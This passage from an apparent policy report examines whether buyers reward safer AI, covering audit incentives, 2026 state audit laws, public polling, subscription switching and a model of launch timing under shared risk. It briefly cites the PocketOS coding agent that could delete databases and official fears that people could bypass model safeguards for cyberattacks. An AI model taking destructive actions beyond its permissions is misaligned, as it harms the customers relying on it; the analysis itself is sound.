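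In the second round, 80% of people who had bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Part of this gap probably arose because people keen to use the AI bid more for the label.

The label's greatest advantage over any real certificate was that participants knew it was perfect, so Erlei and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what verified disclosure can achieve. If buyers only half believed a label, and thought it cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 15%, it would be worth 4.5 coins instead of 9 to a user who cared only about money. Such doubts about real labels can be justified. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between the privacy labels on Apple's app store and the apps' actual policies.

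### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Whether an audit deserves trust depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each hired and paid its own auditor.

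Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

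The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose figures matched the engineers' results.

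Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of plants, but the engineers found readings in that range at 19% of plants.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 in every 100 readings as legal. The reforms reduced this to about five. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

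The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another. Repeating measurements does little good, for example, if plants can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The cleaner air also depended on plants fearing the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the study.

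AI evaluators can face a similar conflict of interest even if they charge nothing. A developer may decide who tests an unreleased model, which version they receive and how long they have. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. Evaluators can protect their access without lying, by wording a finding mildly or leaving a difficult question for later.

AI evaluators may be more reliable than Gujarat's auditors. Many have a public reputation to protect, and other researchers read their work closely, whereas the regulator in Gujarat gave most audits only a token review. But AI evaluators' work may be harder to check. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure, so two teams may get different results because they used different methods.

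Some of Gujarat's reforms could still work for AI. A public body could assign evaluators, developers could pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Customers or their insurers could also pay evaluators directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

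### What the rules of 2026 let a buyer see

Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. New York had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act but removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California followed in September with two laws that set rules for auditors. The US government and the developers have also made voluntary commitments.

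| Measure | Who takes part | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, by law | A summary and a redacted report on whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Which auditors are on the state register |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that verify AI, and developers that choose to use them | An independent assessment, if the developer seeks one and shares it |
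| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whatever the companies choose to publish about the external audit |
| Pledges to embed evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether it has done so. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The auditor must explain its methods, disclose conflicts of interest and describe any important departures from the rules.

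An audit of whether a developer kept its own safety commitments gives buyers evidence about the company's honesty and discipline, but doesn't measure how safe its models are. If one developer promises 20 demanding tests and completes 19, while another promises five easy ones and completes them all, the second may get the cleaner report despite doing much less. The law limits this problem by listing ten subjects that every developer's safety framework must address, but developers still set their own risk thresholds.

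The audits also cover risks that most customers have little selfish reason to act on. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A wrong drug dose for one patient or a leak of a law firm's files falls outside this definition. In the demand model, the audits may raise k, but they do so for harms where the buyer's share of the loss, w, is usually tiny. Governments, insurers and investors may therefore care more about the audits than customers do.

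When developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their own catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part. The summaries must be machine-readable, which should make it easier to build a comparison that ordinary buyers can use. The law firm Akerman describes this as a "buyer beware" approach that requires transparency and then leaves the public to judge.

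Illinois adopted only some of the protections the researchers tested in Gujarat. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract, and the audit rules do not require a second team to repeat any of the work. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A published finding that the company broke its own rules could cost it more if customers notice.

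California's laws focus on who may audit AI systems. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an early version of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. A register could help buyers decide which auditors to trust, but they can't learn the results of an audit from it.

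An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two levels would have given buyers something closer to a restaurant grade. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the law as a voluntary framework, so its effect depends largely on whether buyers notice which developers stay out. MLex (2026) expects California's laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits, because policymakers increasingly do not want AI companies to grade themselves.

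The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes an external auditor, internal controls and a committee of the board. Nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could improve safety by warning directors about a problem, even if customers never heard about it. But the audits would not change customers' sensitivity to safety risks unless the findings reached them.

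Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as whether managers ignored a warning. But they might also grow close to the people they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. Buyers would have more reason to trust embedded evaluators if the company could not remove them or edit their reports.

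### Does publishing bad results punish candour?

Developers can object that publishing audit results rewards those who look least carefully. Suppose two models each have 100 serious faults. One developer finds 40 and fixes 35 of them, leaving 65. The other finds and fixes only five, leaving 95. If both publish what they found, the first reports 40 faults and the second reports five. Buyers who count the faults will choose the more dangerous model, and the first developer will learn to test less.

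The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons shows that being candid about risks can hurt a developer. The demand model also predicts that an accurate audit will reduce sales whenever it finds more risk than buyers expected. But this gives developers a reason to avoid finding risks mainly when each one decides how thoroughly to test. If an independent body runs the same tests on every model, a developer gains nothing by leaving risks undiscovered, and its own testing helps it fix faults before the inspection. Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, could not improve their grade by asking for a shorter inspection.

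What developers publish also matters. A list of everything the testers found would make the careless developer in the example look safer than the careful one. An estimate of the risk that remains after repairs would correct this, but it is much harder to produce, and buyers would have to trust whoever made it. The privacy experiment gives some evidence that buyers can accept an unwelcome number. A known 30% chance of a leak did not reduce the use of AI compared with the neutral version, whereas a vague warning did.

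Some results should stay secret because they would help attackers. Illinois allows developers to redact reports to protect cybersecurity, public safety, national security and trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why. The exemption for trade secrets is the most open to abuse, since a developer might use it to hide an embarrassing result.

Illinois also keeps reports of serious incidents confidential, which may encourage developers to tell the state more. From 2029, a state agency will publish anonymised totals each year. Buyers may then learn that several serious incidents occurred, but not which companies were responsible. They would have to treat the risk as shared by the whole industry, so those companies would lose fewer customers than if the agency had named them.

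## Public awareness of AI risk and what people then buy

Even a clear and trustworthy audit affects sales only if buyers care about the risk it measures. Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI, yet more of them use it every year. Polls are easy to misread on this point because they often merge four attitudes:

1. Awareness is knowing that a risk exists.
2. Worry is being troubled by it.
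3. Distrust is doubting that AI companies will behave responsibly.
4. Willingness to give something up means accepting a higher price, a worse product or no product at all to avoid the risk.

Customers demand safety only if they are willing to give something up for it. In the demand model, awareness and worry can raise m, the buyer's prior belief about the risk. Distrust can lower k when a company reports on its own AI model.

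Many Americans are aware of AI risk, but far fewer know much about the technology. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. But respondents scored an average of 48% when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users were much more confident but scored 49%.

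Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But trust can depend on politics as well as on how companies behave. Rutgers found that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Both groups had the same models to judge, so news about the models can't easily explain the opposite shifts.

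### What Americans worry about

Surveys that repeat the same questions show how worry about AI has changed. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a yearly survey with Bentley University. Reuters reports a September poll of 1,277 respondents. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's figures on jobs.

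| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| Think AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Reuters |
| Expect fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
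| Expect fewer US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | Gallup |
| Expect fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | GovTech |
| Fear AI will make their own job obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | GovTech |

General worry about AI is no higher than it was in 2023 on the two measures that go back that far. Pew's measure of worry rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. The latest rise that Reuters reports is small enough to be due to chance.

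Fear that AI will take jobs has grown on every measure in the table, but job losses mostly don't result from safety risks such as error, misuse or unauthorised action. A model that works perfectly may replace more workers than one that makes mistakes. Fear of losing a job is therefore a reason to oppose AI, but not to choose a safer model.

Privacy is different because the buyer bears the harm and can reduce it by choosing a more careful provider. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, 71% thought more use of AI would make their personal information less secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

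In September, Quinnipiac University found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. These answers do not show how likely people think a catastrophe is, or what they would give up to prevent one.

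### What they do

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Gottfried and colleagues report that 44% of US adults used it in February 2026, up from 18% in 2023, although the comparison is inexact because the question changed. Over those three years, the share of US adults concerned about AI, as measured by Pew, stayed at about half.

Many people who use AI every day are worried about it. In the survey that Rutgers describes, 48% of daily users said they were worried, compared with half of all Americans. Users and non-users differ more in how they expect AI to affect society. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never tried it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects, compared with 47% of all Americans. Pessimism may keep some people from using AI, but using it may also improve people's opinion of it.

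Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay for an AI agent. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay anything, but among people who would pay, trust was not significantly associated with the amount. Distrust may therefore reduce the number of customers AI companies have without lowering what the remaining customers will pay.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure how much existing users would lose without AI. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for an amount drawn at random from seven options between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate the payment users would need to give up the tools.

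| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean payment needed | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed | $3.40 | $11.40 |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI highly, and 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped each person's loss at $500, so the true mean may be higher. But the choice was hypothetical, and answers to hypothetical questions can be unreliable. How much the median rose is also uncertain, because the paper gives the 2025 figure as $2.27 in some places. Still, if the answers are roughly right, half of all users in 2026 would have accepted about $11 to give up every AI tool for a month.

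### Why worry may not reduce demand

People may expect AI to harm others rather than themselves. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on them personally. Workers also worry more about jobs in general than about their own. But in a Quinnipiac University poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

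The harm may also seem too distant to matter. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. These voters can't have assumed that extinction would affect only other people, though some may not have fully believed their answer. Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. If so, demand might barely respond to worry for years and then fall suddenly after a disaster.

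People may also think that their own refusal would change nothing. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a truck driver who fears that AI will take his job: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Such people may still want regulation, as most Americans do. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

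People can support a rule in a poll without having to pay for it, however. Pollsters could test this better by asking people whether they would pay $5 a month more for a safer model, and whether they would vote for a law that made every model that safe and raised every subscription by $5 a month. If many people refused to pay alone but supported the law, this would suggest that they thought acting alone was futile. If they rejected the law too, this would mean that they valued the extra safety at less than $5 a month.

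A user who stops telling a chatbot about their health protects their own information whatever everyone else does, so futility does not explain why people take risks with their own privacy.

### The privacy paradox

The "privacy paradox" is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites research on large collections of real conversations, in which users gave chatbots their health conditions, passport numbers and locations. Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

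People may care less than they say. Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many customers refused to pay even slightly more for a more private option. They also cite research in which people demanded a lot of money to reveal sensitive facts but would pay little to protect them.

Critics of this interpretation argue that people cannot act on a preference if they don't know which product satisfies it. About 60% of the users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person used, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. After adjusting for other factors, people who knew the training policy used 0.34 more of these measures than people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou attributes the problem to a lack of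 information rather than a lack of preference.

The data support a weaker conclusion. Zou estimates that people with the highest level of concern take about 0.67 more protective measures than people with the lowest, twice the difference associated with knowledge. People who care about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy, so their concern could lead to both their knowledge and their precautions.

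Other research suggests that information is not always enough. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that those who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or careful. Some people may prefer not to know. Erlei and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who stood to lose from a privacy violation avoided finding out how likely it was.

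But information can affect which product people choose. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude almost exclusively for mental health and wellness, citing ChatGPT's reputation and Anthropic's "better data privacy protections". This participant wanted the benefits of AI but chose the provider that seemed safer for the most sensitive conversations.

There may be no paradox if people are concerned about privacy but value something else more. A concern score of four out of five doesn't show how much someone would pay. To estimate that, Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. The choices implied that people would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to stop the company from training on them. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount they would pay to avoid human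 review rose to $15.24.

These amounts may be too high, because Zou's estimates exclude the cases in which people rejected both plans. The $11.20 is also nearly as much as the typical user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study would accept to give up AI altogether. A minority with strong feelings about privacy might pay that much, but a typical user probably wouldn't.

### Whether the benefit outweighs the worry

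Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of US adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Since about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users think chatbots make them more productive. Some workers don't really choose whether to use AI. In the survey Rutgers describes, 31% of employed people said their job required it.

The payments that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated should already take the worry into account, so they do not show how large it is. A user who gains $30 a month from AI but has $19 worth of worry about it would need about $11 to give it up, and so would a user who gains $11 and has no worries.

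The payments suggest that many users would leave if they perceived a moderately larger risk to themselves. The median payment of $11.40 a month is about $137 a year, the average loss from a 1% chance of losing $13,700. If every user perceived this additional risk and cared only about the average loss, about half would be better off without AI. This calculation assumes that a year of access is worth 12 times as much as a month and that people's hypothetical answers are accurate.

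The benefits of AI can explain why people don't give it up, but not so well why they don't switch to a safer model, since they would keep most of those benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would need to be paid to give it up. When a risk depends on the provider, as with privacy, it is more plausible that people stay because they don't know which product is safer, or because of the effort or expense of switching. They may have a different reason for staying when everyone shares the risk, as with a catastrophe. The more plausible explanation then is that they think their own switching would do little to reduce it.

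### How attitudes can reach AI companies indirectly

Public attitudes can affect an AI company even if worried people keep their subscriptions, because employers can turn a general concern into a purchasing rule. For example, privacy rules stopped banks and law firms from accepting Anthropic's data retention policy, though this does not prove that public worry changed what the firms bought. Employers can also influence how their staff use AI. In Zou's survey, people whose employers restricted AI used 0.17 more protective measures, about the same difference as an extra point of concern, although cautious people may also be more likely to work for cautious employers.

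Public bodies may do the opposite of what the public prefers. In the same March poll, YouGov found that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. The Pentagon was already demanding that its suppliers accept contracts without such limits.

Employees can pressure a company by leaving. Reuters reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. One resignation does little harm to a large company. But if many skilled people refused to work for careless developers, or demanded higher pay to do so, cutting back on safety would become expensive even if no customer noticed.

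Investors could have a similar effect by paying less for shares in a risky company. Anthropic held a record share sale after a filing with 93 pages of risk warnings, which suggests that any such discount did not prevent it from raising money. Investors may still have paid less than they would have for an equally profitable company with fewer risks.

Worried voters can also ask legislators to act. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Illinois passed its audit law about six weeks later, though the timing does not show that public opinion caused it. New York removed its audit requirement under industry pressure. If few voters rank AI among their most important issues, a legislator can ignore majority opinion with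 little political risk.

Finally, public worry can make a credible audit more valuable, as the demand model predicts and the higher bids for a privacy label after a leak suggest. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, which suggests an unmet demand for information. Distrust makes a company's own claims less persuasive, so an independent auditor has more to add. But people who distrust the whole industry may also distrust its auditors, and then even an excellent result would win few customers.

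## Whether a safer alternative exists and what switching costs

Buyers who believe an audit and care about its result can act on it only if they have something else to use. A safer alternative has to pass four tests:

1. It is safer for the task the buyer has in mind.
2. The buyer knows that it is safer.
3. It does the task well enough.
4. The buyer can get it at an acceptable cost, including the cost of switching.

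The last two tests are matters of degree, because a buyer with a lot to lose will put up with a slower or more expensive product. The second test is harder to get around, because buyers who can't tell which of two models is safer are as likely to switch to the more dangerous one as away from it.

A model can be safe enough for one buyer but not for another. For example, a model that rarely gives bad medical advice may be easy for hackers to manipulate, so it would suit a patient with a question but not a bank that wants an agent to move money.

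### What a buyer can turn to

The obvious alternative is a rival's model, but buyers have several others.

| Alternative | How it could be safer | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model | The rival may have tested it better | Buyers rarely know which model is safer |
| An older or more limited model | It can do less damage, and users have had longer to find its faults | It may make more ordinary mistakes |
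| A model on the buyer's own machines | Confidential data stays in the building | The buyer needs equipment and skilled staff |
| A narrower use of the same model | Fewer permissions limit the damage from a failure | Staff must do or check more of the work |
| No AI | It avoids the model's errors | People make errors too, and may take longer |

Businesses already choose less capable models for some tasks, mainly to save money. Philippe Rambach, the chief AI officer of Schneider Electric, told Fortune (2026) that his company was more deliberately matching tasks to cheaper models that were good enough. A less capable model can do less damage, so these companies may gain some safety as a side effect, though they may also lose some if the cheaper model makes more mistakes.

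A business can run an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download, on its own machines. This removes much of the risk that a provider will leak the business's files. But no provider can then spot misuse or withdraw a faulty version, and anyone who has the model can train it not to refuse requests. An open-weight model can therefore be safer for the buyer while increasing the danger to everyone else.

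Customers can often reduce the risk most cheaply by narrowing what a model may do. PocketOS, for example, could have kept its coding agent but denied it permission to delete databases. The provider then keeps the customer, so it loses little revenue for having sold a risky product.

Some users would lose much more than others by giving up AI altogether. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that AI chatbots were worth $172 billion a year to American adults in 2026. Half of users would have given them up for about $11 a month or less, so nearly all of that value went to the other half.

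### How readily consumers switch

Card payments provide some of the best evidence on how easily paying consumers change provider. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) searched the credit and debit card records of 174 million US consumers for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The records covered 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The main analysis kept only the months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, because those records were more likely to come from the person's main card. This left 82 million consumers, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

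In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' AI services, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all of these customers had basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. People who earned more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earned less than $50,000.

Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the provider, were still paying after a year, a lower share than for many other subscription products. Switching increased when companies released major new models. Paying for two or more services at once, known as multihoming, was common but declined as each provider's products became more capable.

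Egan and colleagues then built a demand model to find out how far customers see the services as substitutes. This is hard to judge from multihoming alone, because someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may just like AI a great deal, or may find that each service makes the other more useful. The two companies are competing for the same money in the first case, while in the second, one company's success helps the other. The researchers separated these explanations by following the same people's purchases over time.

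Researchers found that people differ widely in how much they value AI, but have much weaker preferences for particular providers. Customers are very sensitive to price. They also increasingly treat the services as close substitutes, so a second subscription adds less for someone who already has one.

Many consumers could therefore switch to a safer chatbot without giving up much. If they learned that one provider's model had become dangerous, that provider could lose customers quickly, and most of them would probably go to a rival instead of giving up AI. But the study shows people responding to quality and price. It does not measure safety, and card records don't show why someone cancelled. Consumers may switch every few months for better answers but never for a lower chance of harm, because they can see which model answers better but not which is safer.

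The study also leaves out free plans and business accounts, and it has not yet been peer-reviewed. KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February. The rest can try another free service, so ignorance and habit probably do more than cost to keep them from switching.

British consumers also switch quickly. In Datta, Lambert and Schneider's study of UK bank and card payments, ChatGPT's share of consumer spending on AI subscriptions fell from 74% in December 2025 to 53% the following July, while Claude's rose from 7% to 29%, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. About a fifth of new Claude subscribers had cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Infobae's *El gasto anual de los británicos en inteligencia artificial* (2026). Major Anthropic releases coincided with a 39.5% rise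 in new subscriptions, compared with 10% in a randomly chosen period.

The researchers date the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This timing suggests that customers wanted better products. About a quarter of Claude's gain in spending share came from people moving to more expensive plans.

Existing customers matter less when a market is growing quickly. The share of British adults who paid for an AI assistant rose from 2.3% in June 2025 to 5.1% in June 2026, so more than half of those paying in 2026 had not been paying a year earlier. People choosing their first subscription have no contract to leave, so a company with a bad safety record could fail to attract them even if its current customers stayed.

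Some evidence suggests that consumers switch less than this. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. But the apps may compete less directly than paid plans do, because it is easier to download three free apps than to justify paying for three subscriptions.

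CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank found AI subscriptions "getting stickier" and lasting seven months on average. But with that average, only about 16% of subscribers would remain after a year if the same proportion cancelled every month. The figure could be higher if PNC's average includes subscriptions that are still active.

Habit may still keep many people from comparing products. PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) describes a survey of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform, of whom 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot. These shares add up to 161%, so at least three in ten people must have tried more than one platform, and the figures do not establish PYMNTS's conclusion that most people start with one and stop there. PYMNTS has more persuasive data showing that people often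 use whichever assistant their phone's operating system offers, so the phone's maker may in effect choose how much risk they take.

### What it costs a business to switch

A consumer can cancel one chatbot and open another in a few minutes, but a business may need months. Its switching costs come mainly from four sources:

- **Integrations:** Engineers connect the model to the business's other software and write instructions that suit it. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently.
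- **Testing:** The new model will fail in different places, so the business has to repeat its checks.
- **Contracts:** The business may have promised to spend a minimum amount, and its lawyers and security staff must review any new supplier.
- **Data:** The old provider may hold records or a customised model that the business cannot transfer.

Market Business News also lists employee training among the costs of switching. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) expect switching costs to rise as AI agents learn their users' preferences and habits, because a customer who leaves must start again with an agent that has learned none of them.

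Suppose a clinic would have to spend $60,000 to replace its triage model and expects to use the new one for two years, so switching costs $30,000 a year. If a serious failure would cost $2 million, the clinic would expect to gain from switching only if it believed the new model's yearly chance of failure was at least 1.5 percentage points lower. If audits reveal only half of the true difference, that difference would have to be at least three points. The current provider would keep the clinic's business if the difference were smaller, even though it could still harm patients.

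Switching may be hardest for the most careful buyers, because they have the most tests to repeat. Even the Pentagon, which had other suppliers ready, got six months to phase out Claude. If a hospital takes four months to approve a model, the developer may already have released a newer one. The hospital could reasonably keep a product whose faults it knows rather than switch to an unfamiliar one that is probably safer.

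Small firms seem to switch AI providers more easily. TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* describes data from Capital on Tap, which issues credit cards to small businesses. More than 28% of its customers that bought AI tools paid for two or more providers, and the balance between providers could reverse within three months. Some of the extra subscriptions may be forgotten trials, but others may be deliberate, because a firm that already pays for a second model can move a risky task to it the same day.

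### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The Trump administration had ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, reportedly because officials feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models in cyberattacks. Businesses that relied on either model suddenly lost access to it.

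In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint said people were planning better than ever. He suggested that a business might combine advanced, older and open-weight models, or run some of its AI in the cloud and some on its own machines. Joanna Chen, head of information security at the password manager Dashlane, recommended systems that let a business replace one model with another. She also advised keeping passwords and encryption keys away from AI entirely.

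These businesses were preparing to lose access to a model, and the cyberattacks that worried the government would have harmed many people who were not Anthropic's customers. But a business that can replace its model quickly can do so for any reason, including safety. If preparation reduced the clinic's switching cost from $60,000 to $6,000, a true difference in risk of only 0.3 percentage points, instead of three, would make switching worthwhile.

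Accounts from two security specialists are weak evidence of what businesses in general did, and GuidePoint benefits when companies worry about disruption. A backup improves safety only if someone has tested it in advance, because a business that loses its main model overnight will be tempted to use whichever replacement works first.

### Why the alternatives may share the same risk

Switching does not reduce a buyer's risk if the new model has the same fault. Developers build similar kinds of neural network, use similar training methods and draw on much of the same public text. Choi and colleagues cite research on this "homogenization", the risk that nearly all AI systems inherit the same biases from a few foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. A hospital could replace one medical product with another that runs on the same foundation model.

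Providers also rely on some of the same suppliers, so a fault at a large cloud company could affect several rival models at once. Harvard's D3 research institute counts about 1,600 companies that sell AI applications, but describes the supply of the underlying technology as highly concentrated.

Choi and colleagues analysed how shared risks affect the decision to launch an AI product. In their model, two companies can each launch now or spend a period testing first. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and a company withdraws an unsafe one after paying for part of the harm. A company that launches first keeps more than half the market after its rival launches.

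Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product would earn $100 million a year with the market to itself, and an unsafe one would cost its company $490 million in liability. A company that launches alone now would lose $18 million on average in the first year (0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $490 million). If a year of testing would show for certain whether each product was safe, the companies would do best to agree to wait.

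The two companies may not wait if the first to launch would keep 75% of the market. When both products are safe, this head start is worth an extra $25 million in the second year. If the two risks are independent, both products are safe with a probability of 64%, so the head start is worth $16 million on average, less than the $18 million loss. A company that expects its rival to wait will therefore wait. If the products share every fault, the probability rises to 80% and the head start is worth $20 million on average. Each company then launches early whatever its rival does, although both would earn more by waiting. Even when the risks are independent, both companies can end up launching early because each fears the other will, since they would then split the expected loss.

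Shared faults also leave buyers without a safer product to switch to. If the risks in this example are independent, there is a 32% chance that exactly one product is safe, and in the model its maker then takes the whole market. If the products share every fault, either both are safe or neither is. The company then can't win customers by being the safer choice, which removes one of the largest rewards for careful work.

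Choi and colleagues list switching costs as one reason a company gains an advantage by launching first. Easier switching would therefore make companies less eager to launch early, and it would also help buyers leave. If the first company to launch kept 60% of the market instead of 75%, its advantage would be worth at most $8 million, and neither company would launch before testing.

Shared risks can also make companies launch too slowly. When tests reveal little, each company may prefer to let its rival launch first and learn from the result. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

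The analysis assumes that one period on the market reveals whether a product is safe. But a rare fault might stay hidden for years while customers keep buying the product. The main version also leaves out price competition and differences between products, so it cannot show how much extra buyers would pay for a safer one.

### How the 2007 toy recalls hurt other manufacturers

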